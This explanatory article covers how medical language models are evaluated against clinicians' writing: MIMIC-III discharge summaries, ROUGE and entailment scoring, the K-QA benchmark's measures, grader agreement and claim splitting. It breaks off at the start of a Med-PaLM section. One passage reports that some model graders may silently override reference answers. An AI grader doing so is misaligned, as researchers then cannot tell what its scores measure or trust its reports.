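# Expert-written answers and clinicians' note summaries as evidence about medical language models

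## How clinicians' writing is used to test and train language models

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to produce new text in response to a prompt. Two of its uses in medicine are answering health questions and summarising pat 

ients' notes. The answers run to several sentences or paragraphs and are usually for laypeople. The summaries are for clinicians, and the model produces them from the notes in a patient's electronic health record (the stored notes, test results, orders and other clinical data). Neither task has a single correct output, so researchers commonly grade the output by comparing it with something a doctor or nurse wrote.

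The older way of testing medical models was the multiple-choice exam. MedQA, a widely used set, has questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, report that OpenAI's o1-preview model answered 96% of them correctly. On such an exam, the model only has to pick from a list of answers. It does not have to decide what to mention, what to leave out or how to explain it to a worried person, and it cannot add a false sentence to a correct one. Patients' own questions come without a list of answers and can be loosely worded. In *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) collected questions that people typed to doctors on the online service K Health, including one that asks for medicine for a "cold sore and ulcer that is killing me". Summarising is even less like an exam, because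 the model may have to work from many documents. In the hospital stays that Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) studied in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, there were on average 64 documents behind each summary.

Gong's review of 39 medical benchmarks found that leading models scored 84–90% on licensing-style exams and roughly 45–69% on tests built around clinical practice. The comparison is loose because a share of correct multiple-choice answers and a share of points on a marking scheme are different units, and because the review's search ended in August 2025, several model generations ago. The review's firmer finding is that exam scores had bunched so near the top of the scale that they no longer distinguished between good models. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes such exams as an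 early signal that captures factual recall more than usefulness in practice.

### Three uses of a clinician's text

Researchers can use a clinician's text as a *reference*, scoring the model's output against it. Manes and colleagues had physicians write answers to 201 of the patients' questions, then measured how much of the physicians' content each model's answer contained, so a model lost marks for departing from the physician's answer.

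Clinicians' writing can also serve as a *rival text*, which graders rate alongside the model's output without treating either as correct. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) paired clinicians' accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays with accounts of the same stays written by Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Other clinicians then checked the claims in both accounts against the patient's notes, using the same labels, so the clinician's account could be rated worse than the model's.

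Finally, clinicians' writing can be a *training target*. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on examples of the wanted output, and a hospital's archive contains many possible examples. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, fine-tuned the open model Mistral on hospital documents of this kind. They also used the same kind of text, written by doctors, as the "gold standard" for scoring all five models in their comparison, including Mistral.

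The effect of a clinician's mistake depends on how the text is used. If the text is the reference answer, a model that gets the point right loses marks for it. If graders compare the text with the model's, they may notice the mistake. If the model is trained on the text, it learns to repeat the mistake, or at least to write in a way that makes similar mistakes likely.

### Discharge summaries and the MIMIC-III database

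Much of the clinicians' text in this research comes from discharge summaries, which report a hospital stay when the patient leaves. The responsible physician dictates the summary at discharge, whereas nurses write up their own shifts during the stay, according to *Notes*, part of the documentation for the hospital databases in the online repository PhysioNet. The summary's sections include the chief complaint, the past medical history and the medications on admission. The narrative section, called the *brief hospital course*, describes what the doctors suspected, what they did and how the patient responded. A doctor can often copy a medication list from an earlier note, but somebody has to write the hospital course for each stay.

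Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, call the discharge summary a hybrid because it recounts the hospital stay and also communicates decisions made at discharge, such as changed medicines and follow-up plans. Those decisions may not appear in any earlier note.

Many studies take their discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assembled from the records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) count 38,597 adult patients with 49,785 hospital admissions, all involving intensive care between 2001 and 2012, and 7,870 newborns. The database's makers removed names and other identifiers and shifted each patient's dates by a single random amount, which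 kept the intervals between events intact.

MIT's *The noteevents table* reports 2,083,180 notes. The table below gives the larger categories and one very small one. The counts come from *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025) and most of the percentages from *FineEHR* (2023). The percentage for consult notes, which record a specialist's opinion, comes from *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues, 2020), which excluded patients under 18.

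| Type of note | Number of notes | Admissions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing/other | 822,497 | 51.4% |
| Radiology | 522,279 | 83.0% |
| Nursing | 223,556 | 19.3% |
| Electrocardiogram | 209,051 | 87.6% |
| Physician | 141,624 | 19.2% |
| Discharge summary (with addenda) | 59,652 | 97.6% |
| Echocardiogram | 45,794 | 45.8% |
| Consult | 98 | 0.1% |

Almost every admission has a discharge summary, but fewer than one in five has a physician's note from earlier in the stay. Progress notes, in which doctors record their reasoning day by day, are rarer still. In *DENSE*, Keerthana and Gupta (2025) report them in about 8.56% of hospital visits. According to Chung and colleagues, the database has no notes from ordinary wards, specialist consulting services, the emergency department or outpatient visits. Johnson and colleagues report a median stay of 2.1 days in intensive care and 6.9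 days in hospital, so a typical patient spent most of the admission in places whose notes the database does not hold. A model working from the remaining notes therefore cannot cover everything in the discharge summary, which describes the whole stay.

To reduce the number of records with missing notes, Shing and colleagues kept only hospital stays with at least one admission note, which they expected to have more complete records. That left about 6,000 stays, a tenth of the total. They also pointed out that the gaps are specific to the database. A hospital running a model on its own records would have the missing notes.

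Researchers put up with these gaps because they can get the data. To use the *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), applicants must complete a course on protecting human research subjects and sign an agreement that forbids attempts to identify patients. Approval takes at least a week, and the data are free. When MIMIC-III was released, its makers called it the only freely accessible critical care database of its kind, and PhysioNet credits the permissive access scheme for the database's wide use. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, 15 of which used data from the MIMIC series.

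Shared data let one team check another's results, but they also tie much of the literature to intensive care patients at one American hospital and to the writing habits of its staff. Because so many models have trained on MIMIC-III, testing on it can mean testing models on text they were trained on. *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* avoided ClinicalBERT, a language model specialised for medical notes, for this reason.

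### Text written for research and text written during care

The physicians who wrote the K-QA answers had unlimited time and access to medical reference works, and were told not to use generative AI. They wrote for lay readers, and another physician reviewed their answers. A doctor could answer the questions without knowing the patient's history, so the questions included all the relevant information about the patient.

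A clinician writing a discharge summary, by contrast, is finishing one case among many and writing for colleagues who will take over the patient's care. Hsu and colleagues cite research finding that for every hour with patients, physicians spent another one to two hours on progress notes, results and similar work. As a result, they write, doctors copy large amounts of data into notes and sometimes fail to record what they could have learned only from the patient. *Extractive Summarization of EHR Discharge Notes* (2018) observes that clinicians sometimes include matters in the discharge summary that came up during the stay but were not recorded elsewhere.

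A low score suggests that the model fell short of careful work done under good conditions if the reference answer was written for research. But if the reference is a routine discharge summary, a low score means that the model's text differs from what one doctor wrote on one day, perhaps with more information and less time. One advantage of routine text is that nobody wrote it with a test in mind.

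### Scoring by shared words

The cheapest way to compare an output with a reference is to count the words they have in common. ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a family of scores that does this. Its simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts single words and yields two fractions:

- *Precision* is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the output.
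- *Recall* is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference.

F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

A radiologist's reference reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", which means that the scan shows no clot in the lung's arteries. A model that writes "Evidence of pulmonary embolism" reports the opposite but still gets a high F1 score. All four of its words occur in the reference, so precision is 4/4, and four of the reference's five words occur in the output, so recall is 4/5. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89. A second model that writes "The scan rules out a lung clot" reports the finding correctly but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

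Counting longer sequences of words does not help much. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, still gives the false sentence 0.86. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, gives it 0.89 again. In a summary of several hundred words, losing one "no" would hardly change the score. Newer measures such as BERTScore compare lists of numbers that reflect the words' meanings. McKinney and colleagues find them better at crediting paraphrases, though they can remain insensitive to negations, numbers and names.

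These weaknesses were already known in 2021, when Shing and colleagues called ROUGE alone insufficient and possibly misleading. Researchers still use it because it costs almost nothing and gives everyone the same result, and ten of the 30 studies in Bednarczyk's review relied on automatic measures alone. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) tests a system that builds summaries by picking sentences out of the notes. On hospital courses from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, the system reaches a ROUGE-1 of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for taking the first three sentences. The paper notes that clinicians' references often synthesise information instead of repeating sentences from the source, which makes word matching harder. The higher score shows that the system's word choice came somewhat closer to the doctors', but it does not measure whether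 its summaries were accurate.

### Scoring by statements and entailment

A more demanding method first splits a text into *statements*, each a single checkable claim. A human or machine judge then decides how one text, the premise, relates to one statement, the hypothesis. If the truth of the premise would make the hypothesis true, the premise *entails* it. If it would make the hypothesis false, the premise *contradicts* it. Otherwise, the premise does neither.

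This solves the problem in the example above. "The scan rules out a lung clot" entails "There is no evidence of pulmonary embolism" and contradicts "Evidence of pulmonary embolism". But entailment can hold in only one direction. "She has bacterial pneumonia" entails "She has pneumonia", but not the reverse, so it matters which text supplies the statements.

Precision and recall can also be measured over statements instead of words. Recall is the share of the reference's statements that appear in the output, and each missing statement counts as an omission. K-QA's measures start from the reference, counting the physicians' statements that an answer entails and those it contradicts. Precision is the share of the output's statements that the reference or the patient's record supports. Checking only the reference's statements will miss false claims on subjects that the reference doesn't mention.

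Splitting up the text can change its meaning. For example, "Stop aspirin if the bleeding returns" is safe advice, but a careless split could leave "Stop aspirin" as a separate instruction without the condition.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

The verdict "neither" causes the most confusion. If a summary lists a penicillin allergy but the notes record that the patient has no known drug allergies, the notes contradict the summary. If the notes contain nothing about allergies, the summary's statement is *unsupported*, meaning that the available source does not back it up. It may still be true, since the patient may have mentioned the allergy to the doctor who wrote the summary.

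Dua and colleagues used a language model to split the physicians' discharge summaries from 200 MIMIC-III admissions into 33,522 facts and look for each fact in the earlier notes. The model found support for 18.8% of them, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in summaries that two other language models wrote from the same notes. The physicians had sources that the database lacks, and they were setting out plans as well as reporting events, so the unsupported facts were not necessarily invented. Also, when the notes were long enough to need dividing, a single portion had to support the whole fact, so a fact that a physician had pieced together from several notes could fail. The true level of support is probably higher than 18.8%.

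The result still complicates the use of such summaries as references. By the study's count, a model that reproduced every supported fact would recover less than a fifth of the reference. Across admissions, ROUGE-L tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones, so it does not solve this problem.

Shing and colleagues call a summary *faithful* if it contains nothing from outside its source, and *factual* if any outside information it contains is correct. They argue that faithfulness matters far more in a clinic because a doctor cannot trace a statement that has no source, even a true one. That is a good reason to count unsupported statements, but they are not necessarily errors. The paper's "incorrect hallucination rate" blurs this distinction a little, because it measures the share of a model's output found in neither the notes nor the doctor's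 summary, which could include true statements. Studies define hallucination differently, so a rate means little without its definition.

A summary can also be wrong even when the record supports it. According to MIT's documentation, the echocardiogram reports come from templates, and a report may contain both "Mild PA systolic hypertension" and "Severe PA systolic hypertension" because nobody deleted the wrong line. A summary could give either grade of raised pressure in the lung's artery and still match a line in the report.

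### Rubrics and agreement between graders

Graders can also score answers with a *rubric* instead of a reference answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with points, written for one question. For a parent asking about a feverish child, a physician might award 5 points for asking the child's age, award 5 for naming the signs that call for urgent care, and deduct 5 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that asks the age, names the signs and doesn't recommend aspirin scores 10 out of 10, whatever its wording. One that only asks the age and recommends aspirin scores 0. OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to grade answers in 5,000 conversations, with criteria from 262 physicians. Several different answers can score well on a rubric, but they earn no credit for useful points its author did not foresee and lose no points for unforeseen mistakes.

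Each answer still has to be judged against each criterion. McKinney and colleagues regard human review as the gold standard but acknowledge that it is slow and may not end in consensus. The alternative is a *model grader*, a language model that scores another model's output. They advise choosing a grader from a different family than the models under test, because models can favour text from their own family, and checking a sample of its verdicts against people's. The natural comparison for the grader's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other.

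Raw agreement overstates how consistently two graders judge, because they will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. For example, two doctors might label 100 statements as supported or unsupported. They both choose "supported" for 85, both choose "unsupported" for 5, and disagree on 10, with each doctor choosing "supported" for five of those. They agree on 90% of statements. Each doctor chose "supported" 90 times, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of statements. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When most statements fall under one label, percentage agreement can be high even though kappa is only moderate. For ordered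 categories such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe", weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one.

When graders give numbers, researchers often report the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders or noise. If one doctor always scores two points higher than another, the ordinary correlation between their scores is perfect, but an intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement is below 1. A high value on any of these measures shows that the graders are consistent with one another, but they could all be making the same mistake.

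## K-QA: physicians' answers broken into required and optional statements

In 2024, Manes and colleagues, most of them employees of the online service K Health, released K-QA, a set of patients' questions and physicians' answers. Any long reference answer mixes sentences a patient needs with sentences that are merely useful, and a score that counts them equally is hard to interpret. The team therefore had doctors break each answer into statements and mark the ones a good answer must contain.

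### From patients' questions to marked statements

The questions come from text conversations in English. Software extracted them and discarded those about billing or delivery, which left about 26,000. A medical professional then read them all and kept only those that could stand alone, such as "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?" This excluded questions like "Can this allergic reaction be related to my age?" The final set has 1,212 questions from 1,055 people and covers 172 medical conditions. About two-thirds of the people were between 26 and 45, and fewer than 4% were over 60, so the age group that takes the most medicines hardly appears.

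Six physicians answered 201 of the questions without time limits or AI tools, and another physician reviewed their answers. This took roughly 400 hours, or two hours per answer, and cost about $26,000. The answers average 88 words. The other 1,011 questions have no reference answer.

Six different doctors then split the answers into statements. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, proposed a split for each answer, and the doctors corrected its proposals in about 7% of cases. Most statements are therefore in GPT-4's wording, though their medical content comes from the physicians. There were 1,589 statements, about eight per answer. The same doctors labelled 892 of them *Must Have*, meaning crucial to tell the patient, and 697 *Nice to Have*, meaning informative but not crucial. Every completeness score depends on these labels, but the doctors settled them by discussion, so nobody knows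 how often two doctors working separately would have agreed on what is crucial.

The doctors followed written rules for splitting answers into statements. Each vaccine for a trip to Brazil gets its own statement because each matters individually, but suggestions for a weekly menu stay together as a single Nice to Have. Alternatives also stay together. A diabetic patient with high blood pressure may take an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two kinds of blood pressure drug, but should not take both. If each drug had its own statement, a model that recommended taking both would get full credit for bad advice, so the doctors wrote one statement recommending "either ACE or ARBs, but not both". For the same reason, conditional advice stays in the same statement as its condition.

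However, keeping a statement whole makes it harder to match. A model that recommends an ACE inhibitor and never mentions ARBs has given acceptable advice, but its answer does not entail "not both", so a strict grader would record a missing Must Have.

### The two measures

For each question, a grader gives one of the three entailment verdicts on every statement, with the model's answer as the premise. Two measures follow:

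- *Comprehensiveness* = Must Have statements that the answer entails / all Must Have statements
- *Contradictions* = the number of statements, Must Have or Nice to Have, that the answer contradicts

Manes and colleagues call the second measure the "hallucination rate", though it is a count. It uses a narrow definition of hallucination, which includes only conflicts with something the physician wrote. Nice to Have statements affect only this measure, so a model is not penalized for leaving them out.

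Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain, and the doctors have broken the physician's answer into five Must Have and three Nice to Have statements. The table shows how an imaginary model's answer compares with those statements.

| Statement | Label | In the model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can relieve back pain | Must Have | Present | Entailed |
| People who have had a stomach ulcer should avoid it | Must Have | Present | Entailed |
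| People with kidney disease should avoid it | Must Have | Present | Entailed |
| Women should avoid it in late pregnancy | Must Have | "Safe throughout pregnancy" | Contradicted |
| Back pain with loss of bladder control needs urgent care | Must Have | Absent | Neither |
| Taking it with food can reduce stomach upset | Nice to Have | Present | Entailed |
| Advil is a brand of ibuprofen | Nice to Have | Absent | Neither |
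| Most back pain improves within a few weeks | Nice to Have | Absent | Neither |

The answer entails three of the five Must Have statements, so its comprehensiveness is 60%. It contradicts one statement, so its contradiction count is 1. The mistake about pregnancy lowers comprehensiveness and adds a contradiction, while the missing warning about bladder control only lowers comprehensiveness.

Suppose the answer also said "Take 2,000 mg every four hours." Someone who did so around the clock would take 12,000 mg a day, ten times the limit on American over-the-counter packs. None of the eight statements mentions a dose, so the new sentence contradicts none of them. Comprehensiveness would still be 60% and the count would still be 1. If the physician had mentioned the correct dose, the same sentence would have raised the count to 2.

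Manes and colleagues liken the count to precision and write that it discourages "any sort of false medical statements". The example shows that this claim is too strong, because measuring precision would require checking the statements in the model's answer, and K-QA doesn't do that.

The count also gives a perfect score to an empty answer because, as Manes and colleagues point out, it contradicts nothing. "I don't know" gets a perfect score for the same reason. The count therefore means little without comprehensiveness, on which an empty answer scores 0%.

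### Scores from an earlier generation of models

The published scores are for models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The team tested seven systems, some of them in several versions. In the table below, "examples" means a longer prompt with three sample questions and comments on how to answer them. "Retrieval" means that software first looked up passages on public health websites, such as those of the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, and gave them to the model with the question.

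| System | Comprehensiveness | Contradictions per 100 questions | Statements contradicted, of 1,589 | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4% | 56.7 | 114 | 100% |
| Bard | 62.5% | 28.4 | 57 | 95.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 27.9 | 56 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, examples | 59.5% | 23.4 | 47 | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 50.5% | 17.9 | 36 | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, examples and retrieval | 62.9% | 15.4 | 31 | 96.0% |
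| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 | 48 | 100% |
| GPT-4, examples | 67.7% | 25.4 | 51 | 100% |
| GPT-4, retrieval | 52.2% | 22.9 | 46 | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, examples and retrieval | 65.2% | 24.4 | 49 | 100% |

The lowest contradiction figure, 15.4, is the average number of contradicted statements per question, 0.154, multiplied by 100. Over 201 questions, that makes 31 statements, about 2% of the total, which fits the paper's description of roughly 30. The figure is not the percentage of the model's claims that were false, or the percentage of its answers that contained a contradiction, since one answer can contain several.

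Some of those 31 could matter a great deal. One physician warned that taking Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. A model answered that the two had no known major interactions. Manes and colleagues suggest that the public sources lacked the information and that the model took its absence as evidence of safety.

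The counts are small, so most comparisons between systems are fragile. The paper concludes that the larger GPT model introduces more hallucinations. This holds in three of the four pairings, but with the plain prompt GPT-4 contradicted 48 statements and GPT-3.5 contradicted 56. Retrieval removed 20 of GPT-3.5's contradictions under the plain prompt and 16 when the prompt had examples, but only two of GPT-4's in each case. Part of the benefit came from models declining to answer, because the retrieval prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the sources lacked the answer. GPT-3.5 with plain retrieval left 11% of the questions unanswered. Declining to answer does not account for the lowest figure, which rises only from 15.4 to 16.1 when the team excludes unanswered questions.

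The comprehensiveness scores have no human baseline. The physicians' own answers would score 100% because the statements came from them, and the team did not have a second group of physicians answer the same questions. A reader therefore cannot tell whether 67.7% is close to what another competent doctor would score or far below it. Longer answers also have an advantage in comprehensiveness. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrote 242 words per answer, nearly three times as many as the physicians, and neither measure penalizes burying the important points.

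More recent models have been tested in similar ways but scored on different scales. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models through 30 medical benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest win rate on the open-ended tasks, 0.64, a measure of how often it beat the other models. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) put 400 open-ended health questions to models in nine languages and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 across English and five other widely used languages. Neither score can be converted into a share of Must Have statements, so these results don't show how much of the K-QA physicians' content a current model would cover.

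### Whether three examples taught GPT-4 any medicine

The longer prompt raised GPT-4's comprehensiveness from 57.5% to 67.7%. The model did not change, and the prompt's three examples contain few medical facts (one mentions that the antibiotic Macrobid is not recommended in the last weeks of pregnancy). They could not supply the content of 892 Must Have statements on 201 questions.

The examples in the prompt show what the physicians wanted. Each one gives a question and an answer, calls the answer good and then explains what it lacks, such as a warning for pregnant women, some background on the condition or other possible diagnoses. The prompt also instructs the model to include relevant information that the patient did not ask for and, where relevant, to cover children, pregnancy, allergies and chronic illness. The K-QA paper's example of a Must Have is the full list of reasons not to take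 a drug, so these instructions ask for the kind of content that earns marks. The most likely explanation of the gain is that GPT-4 already had the information but left it out when not asked for it.

Knowledge still plays some part. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by only 3.3 points, perhaps because a weaker model has less to add when asked for more, although it may have followed the instructions less well. The team changed the instructions and examples together, so their separate effects are unknown.

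Both scores are therefore poor measures of what GPT-4 knew. The lower one is arguably a fairer measure of what a patient would receive, since people who ask about yeast infections do not add a paragraph on how to answer. A good doctor mentions pregnancy without being asked, and a model that needs prompting to do so has a shortcoming. But some of the ten-point gap may reflect the habits of one company's doctors, because K Health's team wrote the prompt and its doctors decided what was a Must Have. Researchers could check this by having doctors elsewhere relabel the statements, or by asking the model directly about each statement it had missed.

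### How far to trust the grader

GPT-4 did the grading. To check it, Manes and colleagues took 50 questions with models' answers, 398 statements in all, and had three physicians label each statement as entailment, contradiction or neither. Pairs of physicians agreed on 83.2% of the statements on average, with a Fleiss' kappa (which allows for more than two graders) of 0.70. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 83.0%.

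That is good evidence for the comprehensiveness scores but weaker evidence for the contradiction counts. Only 2% to 7% of all statements in the results above are contradictions. At those rates, the 398 statements would contain between about 8 and 29 of them, and a grader that missed them all would lose no more than seven points of overall agreement. The paper does not break the agreement down by verdict, so it does not directly measure how well GPT-4 finds contradictions.

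The study used GPT-4 to draft the statements and mark the answers, and also tested it. Manes and colleagues acknowledge the problem of testing the model that does the grading.

Two worked examples in the grading prompt show what counts as a contradiction. In one, the reference statement is that a headache lasting more than a few days is no cause for concern, and the model's answer advises seeing a doctor. In the other, the reference statement is that diabetics should avoid sweets, and the model's answer allows sweets once or twice a week. Many doctors would prefer the model's advice about the headache, and standard dietary advice for diabetes allows some sweets. The contradiction count therefore measures disagreement with a physician, who is usually but not always right.

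A better grader does not necessarily solve this. Warner and colleagues note that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers while grading, which they call both a benefit and an issue. If a grader overrides the physician's answer without reporting it, the score may be fairer, but it no longer measures agreement with the reference, and it doesn't show how often this happened. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers in conversations with several turns, reuses K-QA's contradiction prompt almost word for word but adds an instruction not to introduce outside knowledge. This keeps the meaning of the score clear but leaves the physicians' mistakes in the reference.

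### Checking what the answer adds

To catch the ibuprofen overdose, someone has to check the model's claims as well as the physician's. Kim and colleagues (2025) had physicians label each claim in model-written answers to 100 K-QA questions and 100 exam-style cases as true or false. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped 5,755 of those claims into 2,524 longer "snippets" and labelled those too. In the answers to K-QA questions, 12.4% of the snippets were false as general medical statements.

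K-QA's contradictions make up a smaller share of its statements, but the two figures come from different models and have different denominators, so the gap doesn't measure what K-QA misses. The fuller check takes more work because each new model's claims need new labels, whereas physicians can write a K-QA reference once and use it for every later model. Kim and colleagues also found, as Iqbal and colleagues report, that retrieved passages covered only a minority of the information clinicians considered essential and that retrieval could make answers less factual, which is another reason not to generalise from K-QA's results for GPT-3.5.

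HealMed's solution takes less work. Its grader, GPT-5.5, receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gives five scores. It uses the reference to score completeness and agreement with the reference. It scores agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and the risk of harm independently of the reference. Its instructions are not to penalise correct and relevant information "solely because it is absent from the reference answer", but to penalise additions that are wrong or misleading.

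K-QA already satisfies the first of these rules, because it doesn't penalize a model for correct additions. But it usually doesn't penalize false ones either, which is its weakness. HealMed's grader, by contrast, could mark the ibuprofen answer down for the dose even though no physician had mentioned one.

A grader working without a reference has to know the medicine. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's scores with medical experts' on 45 answers in each of three languages. In Thai, the average scores were almost identical. GPT-5.5's average was 0.44 points lower than the experts' in Chinese and 0.76 points lower in Japanese, where there was also almost no agreement about which individual answers were better. In Chinese and Japanese, GPT-5.5 and the experts differed most on agreement with the reference, while medical consensus was the most consistent score across the three languages. This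 gives some support to scoring without a reference, though the samples are small and none of them is in English.

Another option is to evaluate the physicians' answers too, rather than treat them as the answer key. *CQA-Eval* (2025) evaluates K-QA physicians' answers alongside answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Its criteria include whether an answer fits current medical knowledge, addresses the question and communicates risks. The same criteria can be applied to doctors' and models' answers, so a rater who notices a dangerous dose can mark the answer down whoever wrote it.

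### Why conditional advice is hard to split

To check a model's own claims at scale, software has to split its answers into statements, with no doctors to correct them as they did for K-QA. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) show in *MedScore* that this splitting can go badly wrong. They started with FActScore, a widely used method that splits a text into small claims and reports the share supported by a trusted source. Its developers designed it around biographies, where a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" can stand alone, but medical advice is full of conditions, instructions and remarks to the patient.

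One sentence in the K-QA data advises that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctor may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's method turned it into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The original sentence doesn't claim that the tests are rare or uncommon, and the third statement leaves out the condition. A checker could then mark the answer wrong for claims it never made, or approve advice that was right only in some circumstances. Instructions cause a different problem, because "Take 2,000 mg every four hours" is neither true nor false until someone rewrites it as a claim about the recommended dose.

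MedScore's prompt gives the splitting model the surrounding text, eight medical examples and instructions to keep conditions attached. Huang and colleagues tried it on 300 answers that doctors had posted on Reddit and a language model had expanded with explanations and expressions of sympathy. They labelled the claims from three of these answers by hand. Of FActScore's 75 claims, 14 were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39. VeriScore produced ten claims, nine of them valid, but extracted no claims from 15% of the full set of answers. Three answers are far too few to establish error rates, but they illustrate the trade-off between extracting many invalid claims and missing most of the content.

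Huang and colleagues found that the share of supported claims varied significantly with the splitting method, the model used and the source that the checker consulted. When the source is the doctor's original reply and the only verdicts are true and false, a correct explanation that the doctor did not give is likely to count as false. The method also scores only the claims an answer contains, so it does not penalize an answer for omitting the warning about pregnancy. K-QA detects such omissions but can miss errors in claims that the doctor's statements do not cover, so the two methods would work better together than either does alone.

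Iqbal and colleagues argue for larger units than single claims. If software splits "A because B" into A and B, both parts may be true even though B is not the reason for A, and checking them separately misses the error. Their units, called snippets, keep such reasoning together, along with laboratory values and the normal ranges needed to interpret them. In their tests, snippets caught false claims at least as well as single claims did, and grouping helped most with chains of causes and conditions. Because one false claim can be missed among several true ones, their guidelines keep an isolated false claim separate.

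Even a well-formed unit may be true in general but wrong for the person asking. Of the 2,524 snippets, 124 had different labels for correctness in general and correctness for the patient, mostly in the exam-style cases, which describe a particular patient. The annotators also agreed less about what was correct for the patient (kappa 0.47) than about what was correct in general (0.66). K-QA largely avoids this difficulty by excluding questions that depend on a patient's history, but this also removes many of the questions that doctors face.

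### When a physician's answer looks ungrounded

Some automatic measures are meant to detect hallucination from the form of an answer by counting factual claims and references to evidence. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) applied several of these measures to answers from experts and from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 64 questions covered medicine and election procedures, and one physician supplied the medical answers. They treated the experts' answers as the truth.

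On references to evidence, the physician scored 0.00 and the model 1.78. An overall "hallucination score" takes the number of factual claims per 100 words and subtracts the references and any disclaimers that the text is fictional. A higher score is supposed to mean a greater risk of hallucination. The physician's answers score about 14.9, because they contain many facts and cite nothing, while the model's score about 3.2. The model's references did not have to be accurate to improve its score, since mentions of recognisable drugs, conditions and treatment protocols helped it appear grounded.

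The physician said that doctors do not cite sources when they talk to patients. When pressed for a source, he said "med school". The numbers have little general value because they come from one physician and an old model, but many other doctors share the professional habit behind them. Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as an unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. They count a missing source as a reason to call a statement unverified, so much of what a good doctor tells a patient would count as unverified if a model had written it.

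K-QA's physicians consulted PubMed and UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, but its two measures don't take sources into account. Citing a real guideline doesn't raise a model's score, and inventing one lowers it only if the invented guideline contradicts something the physician wrote.

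## Med-PaLM and the headache specialists: experts' answers rated beside the model's

K-QA uses the physician's answer as the answer key, which assumes that it is right. A study can instead have other clinicians rate the physician's answer alongside the model's, with no answer key and without knowing who wrote which.

Researchers collect the ratings in two ways. In *individual rating*, the grader judges one answer at a time on several axes, such as whether acting on it could cause harm. In *pairwise rating*, the grader compares two answers to the same question and picks one on each axis or declares a tie. Pairwise rating picks up smaller differences, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good. For example, two answers about a sprained ankle may both be safe, but only one adds that a person who can't put weight on the foot should see a doctor. A grader asked which answer is more likely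 to cause harm may well pick the other one.

### Med-PaLM and its 140 questions

The best-known studies of this kind come from Google and are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what models can do. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) tested two models built on Google's PaLM. These were Flan-PaLM, trained to follow instructions in general, and Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine. Of the 140 test questions, 100 came from a collection of common search-engine queries that includes "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", 20 were questions people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and 20 were about medicines.

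Some of these questions already had reference answers, but the team did not use them, partly because many came from automated tools or non-clinicians such as librarians. Instead, a panel of clinicians wrote new answers. They had no time limit, could consult reference materials and wrote for a layperson of average reading comprehension. Nine other clinicians in the US, the UK and India rated the answers, one clinician per answer. Five laypeople in India judged whether the answers were helpful.

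| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
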